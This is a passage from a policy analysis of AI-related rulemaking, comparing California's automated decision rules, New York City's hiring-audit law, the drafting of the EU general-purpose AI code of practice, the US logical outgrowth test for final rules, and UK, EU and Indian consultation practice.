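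The agency still had to answer the comments, and some of its answers may matter in later disputes. Critics wanted the rule to say that a human reviewer must have enough time and resources. The agency refused to add this but replied that analysing the software's output "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". If an employer gives a recruiter ten seconds for each application, an applicant's lawyer could use that reply to argue that no human was really involved. The agency also rejected a request to cover only fully automated tools, saying that the privacy law does not limit it to those.

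On the day the board adopted the rules, CalChamber (2025) complained that board members had "seemingly ignored some 400 pages of public comments". The complaint is hard to reconcile with the May revision. Both sides' unhappiness with the result is poor evidence of a fair compromise, since the Chamber had won its largest requests and the coalition had lost most of its own.

### New York City's hiring rule

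New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* governs software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The audit compares how the software treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The law applies to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to decide what that phrase meant.

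The department published a draft in September 2022, held a hearing in November and revised the draft in December, as CIO Dive reported. It held another hearing in January 2023, issued the final rule that spring and began enforcing the law on 5 July. Under the final rule, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, software substantially assists a decision only if:

- its output is the only factor
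- its output counts for more than any other factor
- the employer uses its output to override a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement

This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "substantially assist". If an employer gives the software's score 30% of the weight and gives an interview and a written test 35% each, the score could decide many close cases, but the law would not apply. The New York rule is still wider in one respect than the one California adopted, because it covers a recruiter who reads the whole application but gives the score the most weight.

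The department had already put the three-part test in its September draft, so the comments did not create it. They may have led the department to narrow it slightly. The September version also covered software that an employer used to "modify" a person's conclusion, while the later versions mention only overruling it. The department also widened the final rule by dropping a condition in the December draft that limited it to models refined with certain statistical checks. The three-part test, the narrowest part of the New York rule, therefore came from officials. They may have talked informally with employers or vendors first, but comparing the drafts cannot show whether they did.

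Few employers seem to have published anything under the law. *Null Compliance* (2024) found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. It could not establish how many of the others were breaking the law, because some may have used no such software and some may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The department cannot easily tell either, because employers do not have to report that decision to anyone.

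In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the department had found one violation, while the auditors found 17 possible ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller's office said the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits.

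The department agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council has also ordered a study of how such software affects employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

### Workable or weakened

Defenders of the New York rule can argue that employers are able to apply its definition and that the department failed to enforce it. The audit partly supports this, since the state's auditors found far more possible violations under the same rule than the department did. But the definition also makes enforcement harder. To show that an employer is covered, an inspector may have to learn how much weight its recruiters give a score, and employers have little reason to record that. If officials cannot check whether the rule applies, it is not very workable, even if companies find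 it easy to follow.

In the second round of comments, critics warned California that businesses had used human involvement to get around New York's law. The agency replied that a business could not exempt itself from the rules by certification, because using covered software without complying would break the law. That is correct, but the same was true in New York, and the reply does not explain how the agency would detect violations.

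California's regulator will have somewhat more information than New York's. An employer cannot avoid California's rule by having a person approve the software's results without reviewing them. An employer that uses software to infer a job applicant's abilities from systematic observation, such as a recorded interview, must carry out a risk assessment even if a person makes the final decision. It must also report to the agency how many assessments it has done, and a manager must certify the report under penalty of perjury. The agency would not learn of every hiring program this way, but New York's law has no similar requirements.

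The argument that California produced a workable rule is strongest for its removal of the provisions on advertising and AI training. Proposition 24 mentions neither AI nor advertising by a company to its own customers, so both provisions were open to challenge in court, and a loss could have delayed the rest of the rules. Board members also said they could revisit the rules if they proved inadequate, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*.

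The critics have the better argument on human involvement. The agency itself said the law did not confine it to fully automated decisions, so it could have kept the "key factor" test. It chose a test that leaves out most decisions in which software advises and a person decides, even though people often defer to the software. Dropping the notice after an adverse decision is also hard to defend on grounds of cost, because the employer already knows it used the software and has to tell the worker about the decision anyway. The Chamber's campaign and the movement towards its position are well documented, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires showing that the narrower rule is worse for the public.

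California has no compliance record yet, because the duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027. The agency's estimate of 5,233 businesses is a rough benchmark for compliance. If only a few hundred businesses give notices in the first year, either the agency misjudged how many companies let software decide alone, or employers are exempting themselves as the unions predicted.

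## How the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was drafted

Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose AI models to the AI Act late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT had become popular, and left most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, three months before the duties began. If there was no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could set common rules in an implementing act.

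### Nine months and three drafts

The European Commission's AI Office organised the work, and thirteen independent experts wrote every draft. The Office appointed these experts, who included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting, according to the Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The participants included AI developers, companies that build on their models, charities, academics and copyright owners, and they worked in four groups of about 300 people each.

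| Stage | Date | Time since previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Opening meeting | 30 September 2024 | |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 6 weeks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 5 weeks |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 12 weeks |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 17 weeks |

The plan gave participants two weeks to comment in writing on each draft. They had 19 days for the third, but the second came out six days before Christmas. A company with a policy department could meet these deadlines more easily than a charity with one or two people following the whole process.

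Participants could also speak at meetings, but few did. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* puts the limit at ten speakers a meeting, chosen in advance. Everyone else could answer polls or submit written questions. Some limit was necessary, since giving all 300 members of a group two minutes each would have taken ten hours. Participants also said they sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it, which is harder to excuse. Their interviews appear in *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and written with its German counterpart LobbyControl.

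The Commission called model developers the "main addressees" of the code and also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft, and the fourth round was in late March 2025. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, on 24 March. In *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC thanked the chairs for that workshop and praised their openness throughout. But BEUC also acknowledged that little room remained for substantial changes, and a participant from the free-speech group Article 19 said the chairs had told the workshop the same.

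### Discrimination and child abuse

The second draft divided the dangers of the most capable models into two lists. Developers would have to assess the systemic risks on the first list, which included nuclear risks, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination. The second list had much weaker requirements and already included most risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Google and Microsoft asked to move discrimination to the second list. The third draft moved it there, in an appendix of risks for "potential consideration" that also covered child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

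The change also affected other parts of the safety chapter that applied only to risks the developer had selected. For example, a model might rate job applications lower when the applicant has a foreign-sounding name. If its developer had not selected discrimination as a risk, outside evaluators would not have to look for it, and the developer could decline to share information about it with a company building hiring software on the model. Sixteen organisations and individuals set out this problem in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge.

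The signatories also responded in the letter to the chairs' reasons. The chairs wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights and child abuse material. The chairs also thought these harms arise more clearly in finished products than in the underlying model, and that the companies selling the products were therefore better placed to deal with them. The signatories answered that the AI Act puts duties on both those companies and model developers, and that a developer's training choices affect how a model treats people.

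The hardest disagreement was over the Act's definition of systemic risk. It covers a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the same sentence includes fundamental rights among the things such a risk may harm. The chairs relied on the first part. Much weaker models also discriminate, so discrimination does not seem specific to the most capable ones. The signatories relied on the second part and on the number of people a widely used model reaches. The chairs' reading is plausible for bias, but it gives the words "fundamental rights" little effect. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also objected, including Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators. They wrote to Virkkunen of their "grave concern", as reported in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

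The critics got part of what they wanted. Under the final text, developers of models with systemic risk must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other systemic risks and consider fundamental rights when they do. The text gives discrimination, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples. Each developer decides whether any of these is a systemic risk for its model, so it must consider discrimination but may conclude that it doesn't have to do anything more.

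### Copyright and record-keeping

One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies resisted the copyright provisions even more than safety testing. Two of those provisions started out strict and became weaker in the third draft. After that, one became stricter and the other became weaker still.

| Provision | Earlier drafts | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data obtained from others | Developers carry out copyright checks | Developers make reasonable efforts to get adequate information | No specific duty |
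| Copying of protected works in a model's output | Ban on infringing uses of the model | Developers make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Developers build in proportionate technical safeguards to prevent it, and ban infringing uses in their terms |

The final text also commits developers not to bypass paywalls and to keep their web crawlers off known piracy sites. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for large technology companies, said the parts on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse since the previous draft, which suggests that the changes did not all favour industry.

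The third draft made record-keeping stricter by requiring developers to keep a standard form describing each model until ten years after they withdrew the model. BEUC considered this an improvement, and the final code kept a ten-year period. Keeping the form places little burden on a developer, though, and the drafters were more likely to weaken provisions that could change how companies train or release a model.

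The number of commitments fell from 18 in the third draft to 12 in the final text. The lower count is weak evidence that the code became less strict, because the chairs could merge two commitments without removing anything from either.

### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and had used them to weaken the code. They had three main kinds of evidence:

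- a reported list of the companies invited to the developers' workshops, nearly half of them American
- interviews with participants, some of them anonymous
- confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments, which asked in identical wording for discrimination to become an optional risk

According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, a Commission spokesperson denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The claim of equal access is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, which lists workshops for developers in addition to the meetings open to everyone. A better defence would have been that the unequal access was justified, since the Act gives civil society only a supporting role and developers know most about their own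 models.

Google had complained in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that developers met the chairs in private workshops. Participants said the organisers had promised to circulate minutes and had not done so. Outsiders therefore could not dispute what developers told the chairs, which they could have done in an open consultation.

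There is strong evidence that companies had access to the drafting process, but weaker evidence that they influenced the code. They asked for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional. The chairs made this change, but they gave their own reasons and may have reached the same view independently. On Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the lobbying papers go a long way towards showing intent, but they don't show that lobbying caused the change. The identical wording probably means that Google and Microsoft coordinated, as the campaigners say, although both could have copied it from a trade association.

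The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office. The Commission hired the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Participants said the consultants collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which sells AI services and works with several of the largest developers, bought Intellera in April 2024. Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the think tank.

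Hundreds of organisations responded in two weeks, so the chairs probably relied on summaries for much of what they knew about the responses. Nobody has shown that the consultants slanted any of these summaries. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

In June 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. They argued that the Commission should have rejected Wavestone and Intellera under EU rules on public contracts. The complaint seems to have had no result. In spring 2026 Anjinho, the Ombudsman, described three open inquiries on AI in the EU administration, none of them about the consultants (*Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, The Brussels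 Times).

### Four months without a public draft

Written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, and the public did not see another version until the final text on 10 July. In between, the chairs revised the code in private while consultations with developers continued. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and sole access to the latest text. Neither writer is neutral. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director who worked on fundamental rights, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, which had signed the open letter. But a cross-party group of MEPs made a similar complaint about the final draft, saying that most developers had reportedly received the full text and that the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes,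 including the removal of some public transparency measures and a weakening of risk assessment.

Benifei was one of those MEPs, but he also said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The private stage therefore produced changes in both directions. The public cannot tell who asked for which changes, because the chairs had no duty to answer comments one by one.

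Industry criticized the code both in draft and in its final form. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, and Google and Microsoft said the requirements went beyond the Act. The American government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code. In July the CCIA said the final version was overly prescriptive and went beyond the Act's scope, and that companies needed more time.

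Most of the large developers signed anyway. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

### The power not to sign

The code needed the developers' signatures, which gave them influence they could not have gained by submitting comments. The code would still have worked if a writers' association had walked out, but hardly anyone would have been left to follow it if Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all refused to sign. A civil society participant told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" without those signatures, so the drafters had to give the companies enough to get them to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials made the problem worse by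 treating signatures as the measure of success, when the code was meant to be a technical aid to compliance.

The Commission had leverage over developers that refused to sign. They must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do, which takes more work. The Commission could also have imposed rules by implementing act, but that threat became less credible as August approached, because officials would have needed months to write the rules and get them through a committee of national governments. With two or three years to draft the code, the Commission could have let a company refuse and started on binding rules. The short deadline and the code's voluntary status therefore each made the other a bigger problem for the Commission.

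The August list of signatories does not show whether the chairs needed to make concessions. Companies signed a text that their own trade association had just condemned. They may have been bluffing, but it is equally possible that the concessions were just enough. Meta's refusal suggests that at least one threat was real, although Meta had indicated in February, before the chairs published the third draft, that it would not sign, so its objection may have had little to do with the details.

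Broad participation in the drafting helped mostly outside the meetings. Hundreds of people had read the third draft closely enough to notice that it moved discrimination to an appendix, and within weeks they could explain the consequences. They then put pressure on the Commission through open letters, the press and sympathetic MEPs. The final text partly returned to the position they wanted. If a closed expert group had drafted the code, the change might have gone unnoticed until the code was finished.

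Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Another participant said that the Commission could use the presence of those who stayed to make the code look legitimate, but that the minimum requirements might fall further if they left. Virkkunen later described the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders", a description that the MEPs and campaigners who objected to how the final months were handled would not have used. If the code had been a binding implementing act, stakeholders would normally have had four weeks to comment on a public draft, and Meta would have had to comply as well. But they would have had far less opportunity to shape it early on, and no direct contact with the people writing it.

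### The energy exemption

A late dispute over energy reporting tested whether the code could be corrected once the chairs had finished. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, and if the figure is unknown, they may base an estimate on the computing resources they used. According to the Green Software Foundation, a non-profit that promotes low-carbon software, the code includes energy in its standard form but exempts developers that lack critical information from their supplier of computing power or hardware.

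The Act seems to have anticipated that problem, since it asks for a rough estimate. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips rated at 700 watts each and runs them for 90 days. Even if the data centre will not share its meter readings, the developer can estimate that the chips used up to about 15 million kilowatt-hours (10,000 × 0.7 kilowatts × 2,160 hours), before counting cooling and other equipment.

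In late July 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP, called the exemption a loophole and urged the Commission to fix it in its upcoming assessment of the code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). On 1 August, the day before the duties began, the Commission found the code adequate. Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman in October.

The Commission held that it could decide only whether the code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it. Ombudswoman Anjinho opened an inquiry in February 2026. She asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code, and how it would decide whether to approve the code by implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. Lagodinsky wanted the Commission to approve it this way, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission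 for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

The European Ombudsman has since closed the inquiry. Her *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), published on 8 October, encourages the Commission to meet the AI Act's aims on energy data. This response is milder than her finding of maladministration over urgent legislation. The Commission has separately consulted on how to measure AI's energy use, as part of a study that could lead to a measurement framework and an energy label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

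If the Commission's view of its powers is right, it could have removed the exemption in August 2025 only by rejecting three chapters that had taken nine months to write, with no replacement ready. Officials were unlikely to do that over one line in a form. Even a small error in the code could therefore remain after someone had pointed it out. The AI Office can encourage a revision, but developers would be free not to sign the new version.

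## How far a final rule may depart from its draft

The experts who wrote the EU's code of practice kept revising it for four months after the last public draft, and no law limited how much they could change. American agencies have less freedom, because their final rule must be a logical outgrowth of the proposed rule. A judge who decides that the public could not have anticipated a change can send the rule back to the agency or vacate it, even if the change was an improvement.

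### Where the test comes from

The phrase "logical outgrowth" isn't in the Administrative Procedure Act. Judges derived it from section 553, which requires an agency's notice to set out the draft rule or at least say what subjects it will deal with. People have a right to comment, but they can't comment on something they have no reason to expect, so the notice has to prepare them for the final rule. The agency must also consider the comments, which would be pointless if it could not change the draft in response. If every change required a new notice, comments on the second draft would lead to changes that required a third. In *AFL-CIO v. Donovan* (1985), a federal appeals court wrote that the procedure "rests on the expectation that the final rules will be somewhat different".

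Courts therefore have to allow some changes and forbid others, and they decide by asking whether a reader of the notice could have foreseen the change. In a common wording of the test, a change is lawful if "interested parties should have anticipated that the change was possible" and so should have commented on the subject during the comment period. Judges applying the test don't consider whether the change was wise or how many words the agency altered.

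### Flavoured milk and home carers

In 1979 the Department of Agriculture proposed new rules on the foods that a nutrition programme could give to low-income mothers and young children. Officials were worried about sugar and discussed its presence in cereal and juice, but they left flavoured milk on the list of approved foods, where it had been for years. Seventy-eight commenters, most of whom ran the programme locally, asked the department to remove flavoured milk, and it did so in the final rule. The chocolate makers' trade association sued, arguing that the draft had given it no reason to comment. In *Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block* (1985), a federal appeals court ordered the department to reopen the comment period.

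The department argued that everyone knew sugar was under discussion. The judges replied that officials had named the foods whose sugar concerned them, so a reader who saw that flavoured milk was not among them would reasonably conclude that it would not be restricted.

The U.S. Supreme Court allowed a bigger change in *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007). Federal minimum-wage and overtime laws exempted workers who provided companionship to the old and infirm. In 1974 the Labor Department proposed to deny the exemption to many carers who worked for agencies rather than for families, but its final rule exempted them all. Evelyn Coke, a home carer who sued her former employer for unpaid wages decades later, argued that the public had received no warning of the change. All nine justices disagreed, reasoning that the proposal showed the department was considering the question and that an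 agency may decide against what it proposes.

Both agencies' final rules contradicted their drafts. But the Labor Department had raised the question that it later answered the opposite way, while the Agriculture Department had never raised the question of flavoured milk. An agency can therefore lawfully reverse a whole proposal if it raised the issue in the draft, but removing even one item from a list can be unlawful if it did not.

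### An electric car rule with two faults

Thirteen states and a business group brought *Iowa v. Wright* (2025), which was decided by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers much of the Midwest. The case concerned how to express an electric car's efficiency in miles per gallon, so that carmakers can count electric cars towards federal fuel economy standards. The Energy Department sets a conversion figure in watt-hours per gallon, which officials divide by the watt-hours a car uses per mile. Since 2000 the figure had included a multiplier of 1/0.15, or almost seven, which made electric cars look far more efficient than they were. The table shows the result for a car that uses 250 watt-hours per mile.

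| Version | Conversion figure | Miles per gallon |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 rule | 82,049 | 328 |
| April 2023 draft | 23,160 | 93 |
| March 2024 final rule, from model year 2030 | 28,996 | 116 |

In the draft, the department proposed to drop the multiplier at once and to base the rest of the calculation on forecasts of how the country would generate electricity from 2027 to 2031. Some commenters worried that carmakers could not adjust so quickly, so the final rule phased the multiplier out by 2030. Others pointed out that people drive cars for much longer than five years. The department then replaced the five-year forecast with one covering forty years, weighted by how far it expected the cars to travel each year.

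The judges found that keeping the multiplier, even temporarily, exceeded the department's powers. Congress had told the department to base the figure on factors such as the scarcity and value of fuels, but the department was using the multiplier to encourage companies to make electric cars. Better notice or more comment periods could not have fixed this, because Congress had not given the department that power. Commenters had raised the legal objection, and the department had answered it.

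The judges held that the statute allowed the forty-year method, but that the department had not given fair notice of it. The department's side argued that officials had asked for comments on their forecasts and had mentioned a car's useful life in the notice. An energy-efficiency group had also proposed almost the same method. The judges answered that the request for comments seemed to concern the five-year average, and that officials had listed several alternatives without including this one. They added that an agency "cannot bootstrap notice from a comment", because a few sophisticated observers may foresee something that most interested readers do not.

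The states could show that the poor notice had harmed them just by pointing to arguments they would have made. For example, the forty-year figures depended on the assumption that electric cars last as long and travel as far as other cars, which commenters had hardly discussed.

The court vacated the whole rule because the department lacked the power to keep the multiplier. If poor notice had been the only fault, the judges might have left the rule in force while the department corrected it. But two months earlier, the same court had vacated another agency's rule for a purely procedural fault. Vacating the rule also revived the 2000 version, which included the multiplier, an odd result for states that had complained about its effects.

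Courts can leave a rule in force temporarily even after finding that the agency gave inadequate notice. In the D.C. Circuit's *City of Billings v. TSA* (2025), the Transportation Security Administration had shown its draft rule on searching airport workers only to airport operators. The judges thought the workers should have had a say too, and vacated the rule. But they delayed the order until the agency could write a proper rule, because ending the searches might put passengers at risk. A court might well do the same with an AI safety rule issued without proper notice.

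### When an agency retreats

When an agency proposes a strict rule and issues a weak one, people who preferred the strict version can do little about it, even though the draft may have changed a great deal. In 2016 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management proposed to overhaul its rules on air pollution from offshore oil and gas production. In 2020, under a new president, it adopted a few of the changes and kept the old system. Five environmental groups sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on the case, *Healthy Gulf v. Bureau of Ocean Energy Management*, in 2026.

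Both sides wanted the judge to use something other than the ordinary *State Farm* test of whether an agency gave adequate reasons. The environmental groups asked for a fuller explanation, which the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Fox* decision sometimes requires when an agency reverses a policy. The bureau asked for the logical outgrowth test, which an agency that partly retreats will usually pass.

The judge rejected both requests. "A proposed rule is not a policy", the judge reasoned, so an agency that drops one has not reversed anything and does not have to give any extra explanation. The logical outgrowth test determines only whether the public had notice, and an agency that passes it must still show that its reasons make sense.

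The bureau did that easily. The 81 comments it received included an industry estimate that the draft would cost more than $3.4 billion over ten years, over ten times the bureau's own figure. The bureau accepted that it had underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits, and the judge declined to second-guess that conclusion.

Together with *Coke*, this decision makes it easier for an agency to weaken a draft than to strengthen it. If an agency proposes that AI developers hire outside testers, it can drop the idea after one comment period, but it would have to consult again before requiring a licence. This makes some sense, because keeping the existing law seldom surprises anyone. But people who support a draft have to submit comments defending it with evidence, since the agency may abandon it without consulting them again.

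### How the test shapes drafts

As Pierce complains, agencies respond to the test by publishing drafts that are already close to final. Courts have mostly prevented them from instead writing notices so vague that a reader could expect almost any final rule. The Eighth Circuit faulted the Energy Department for not giving notice of the range of alternatives it was considering, and other courts require agencies to describe that range with reasonable specificity.

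The test also gives officials a reason to turn down good ideas. Suppose an agency proposes to regulate AI models by the computation used to train them, and a commenter shows that it would be better to measure how long a model can work on a task without help. Officials could adopt the idea and risk losing in court, publish a second notice and wait, or reject the idea, which requires only a sensible reason. Rejecting it is usually easiest, so a test meant to protect commenters can make their best comments less useful. In *Iowa v. Wright*, the department acted on a comment and lost partly for that reason.

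The best defence of the test is that commenters seldom get to answer one another. Many comments arrive near the deadline, and an idea that persuades officials may have a flaw that a rival company or an engineer would quickly spot. This defence is strong when the new idea burdens people who had no reason to read the draft, but much weaker when the idea only makes a duty easier to meet.

Agencies have several ways to keep their options open:

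- They can propose a range instead of a single number.
- They can ask about specific alternatives and print draft wording for each. *Iowa v. Wright* suggests that a general invitation to comment on a method is not enough.
- They can issue a supplemental notice, which covers only the new idea and often has a shorter comment period.
- They can finalise the parts that readers expected and propose the new idea separately. It helps to state that the parts can stand alone. The electric car rule had no such clause, and the judges treated its parts as variables in one equation that stood or fell together.

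Proposing ranges and alternatives gives better notice, but commenters must then argue about every version the agency might choose, which adds to the overload that Wagner describes.

An agency deciding whether to issue a supplemental notice has to weigh the delay against the risk of losing in court without one. Suppose the notice would take four months, and losing would mean spending twenty months redoing the rule. The notice then saves time on average if the chance of losing without it is greater than 4/20, or one in five. But an agency head whose president leaves office in three months may skip the notice even when the risk is much higher, because a successor would have to deal with the loss.

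### Four versions of a reporting rule

Suppose an agency proposes a rule much like the one the Commerce Department abandoned. It would require any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report quarterly on its safety tests and security measures. In the notice, officials write that they are considering thresholds from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ and ask how developers should count operations. The table sorts four possible final rules.

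| Final rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 3 × 10²⁶ | Allowed | The number is within the published range |
| Companies report test results but not security measures | Allowed | The draft raised the question and, as in *Coke*, the agency may decide against its own proposal |
| Companies must also count the operations a model uses when it answers customers | Doubtful | Officials asked about counting but did not mention this method |
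| Any company whose AI product has more than ten million users must report | Unlawful | Companies with small models had no reason to read the notice |

The agency has a decent argument for the doubtful version, because it asked a direct question about counting and the operations a model uses after release are an obvious candidate. But the Energy Department had also asked about its method and still lost, and the change could extend the rule to a company that trained a modest model and then sold it to millions of people. Officials could remove nearly all the doubt by adding one sentence to the notice saying that they might count use as well as training.

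The agency might defend the user threshold by arguing that the subject was always which AI companies should report. But any change would pass if a court described the subject broadly enough. A similar argument about sugar failed for that reason in *Chocolate Manufacturers*.

The range of thresholds published in the draft matters too. If officials had proposed 10²⁶ and mentioned no other numbers, they could probably raise the threshold in the final rule. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would be riskier, because a company that had trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations might have concluded that the rule would not apply to it.

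### California, the United Kingdom and the EU

California's Administrative Procedure Act sets explicit limits on changes to a draft rule, whereas federal judges had to infer them. A California agency can freely correct grammar and make other insubstantial changes. It can make a larger change without starting again only if the change is "sufficiently related" to the original text, meaning roughly that a reasonable member of the affected public could have seen from the notice that it might happen. This is close to the federal test, but for these larger changes the agency must also publish the new text with the changes marked, take comments for at least 15 days and answer them. A change that isn't sufficiently related needs a new notice and another 45 days for comment.

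California's privacy regulator used the state's shorter procedure when it narrowed its rules on automated decision-making technology, and it allowed 24 days for comment. Federal agencies do not have to seek comment again on a foreseeable change. A California office also checks the procedure before a rule takes effect, so a mistake should come to light within weeks. By contrast, the court vacated the Energy Department's final rule seventeen months after it was issued. The drawback of the shorter procedure is that its 15-day minimum gives little time to anyone who is not already following the rule closely.

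The United Kingdom has no general law that requires ministers to consult. The duty can come from a particular statute, a promise or an established practice. But once officials do consult, they must do it fairly, and judges usually apply four principles from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*:

- Officials consult while the proposal is still at a formative stage.
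- They give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently.
- They allow adequate time.
- They take the responses into account conscientiously.

The Gunning principles don't specify when officials must consult a second time. In a 2002 case about hospital services in East Kent, a High Court judge weighed the duty to consult against health managers' need to reach a decision. He held that they had to consult again only if there was a "fundamental difference" between the plan they had consulted on and the one they wanted to adopt. Campaigners for Wythenshawe Hospital in Manchester lost a similar argument in 2016. This test depends more on the size of the change than on whether anyone could have foreseen it, so it probably leaves officials more room than the American test.

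British challengers also find it harder to get a remedy than American ones. Since 2015, judges must normally refuse one if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the error. In *Iowa v. Wright*, the states only had to raise enough uncertainty about whether their comments would have had some effect.

British officials can reduce the risk of having to consult again by consulting on several options. In December 2024 the government asked for views on four options for how copyright law should treat AI training. It said it preferred the one that would let developers use works unless the owners opted out, but because it had described all four, it could choose any of them with little risk of needing a second consultation. If it made the change through an Act of Parliament, no court could strike down the Act over a poor consultation.

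In the EU, the main limits on changing a draft protect governments and the European Parliament, not the public. The public has four weeks to comment on a draft delegated act, and the Commission can then change the draft without publishing it again. Under a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions, it must let experts from the member states respond to any change of substance. The Parliament or the Council can then block the act, normally within three months. If the Commission consulted on raising the AI Act's threshold to 10²⁶ and then chose 10²⁷, a commenter who felt misled would have to persuade the Parliament or the Council to object.

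Legislators have even more freedom to change draft laws. In the 2016 agreement, they committed to assessing the impact of their own substantial amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary.

EU judges already enforce something like the logical outgrowth test on subjects where the treaties require the Council only to consult the Parliament. The Court of Justice has held that the Council must consult the Parliament again if the final text differs in substance from the one the Parliament saw, unless the changes are essentially those the Parliament asked for. This exception is more generous than the American rule, under which an agency can't rely on a commenter's request as proof of notice. The rules may differ because the Parliament is a single body with little reason to object to changes it asked for, whereas a change one commenter asks for may harm another.

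### India's three-hour limit

India's rules for online intermediaries cover companies that host or carry other people's content, including large social networks. A company that breaks the rules can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. On 22 October 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published a draft amendment on deepfakes and other synthetic media. Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed rules for AI generated content amid deepfake concerns* (2025) gives the deadline for comments as 6 November, fifteen days later. A 2014 government policy calls for at least thirty days.

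The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) defines synthetic content and requires labels on it. Users of large platforms would have to declare whether their posts were synthetic, and the platforms would have to check. The existing rules already required companies to remove unlawful content within 36 hours of a court or government order. The draft only clarifies that this duty also covers synthetic content, and does not change the time limit.

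The ministry issued the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, lists the new time limits.

| Duty | Old rules | October 2025 draft | February 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unlawful content after a court or government order | 36 hours | No change | 3 hours |
| Act on complaints about nudity, sexual content and morphed images | 24 hours | No change | 2 hours |
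| Act on other requests for removal | 72 hours | No change | 36 hours |
| Resolve general complaints | 15 days | No change | 7 days |
| Use automated tools against unlawful content (large platforms) | Platforms must "endeavour" to do so | Tools also cover synthetic content | Mandatory |
| Label synthetic content | No such duty | Label fills at least 10% of the image, or the first 10% of the audio | Label is clear and prominent |

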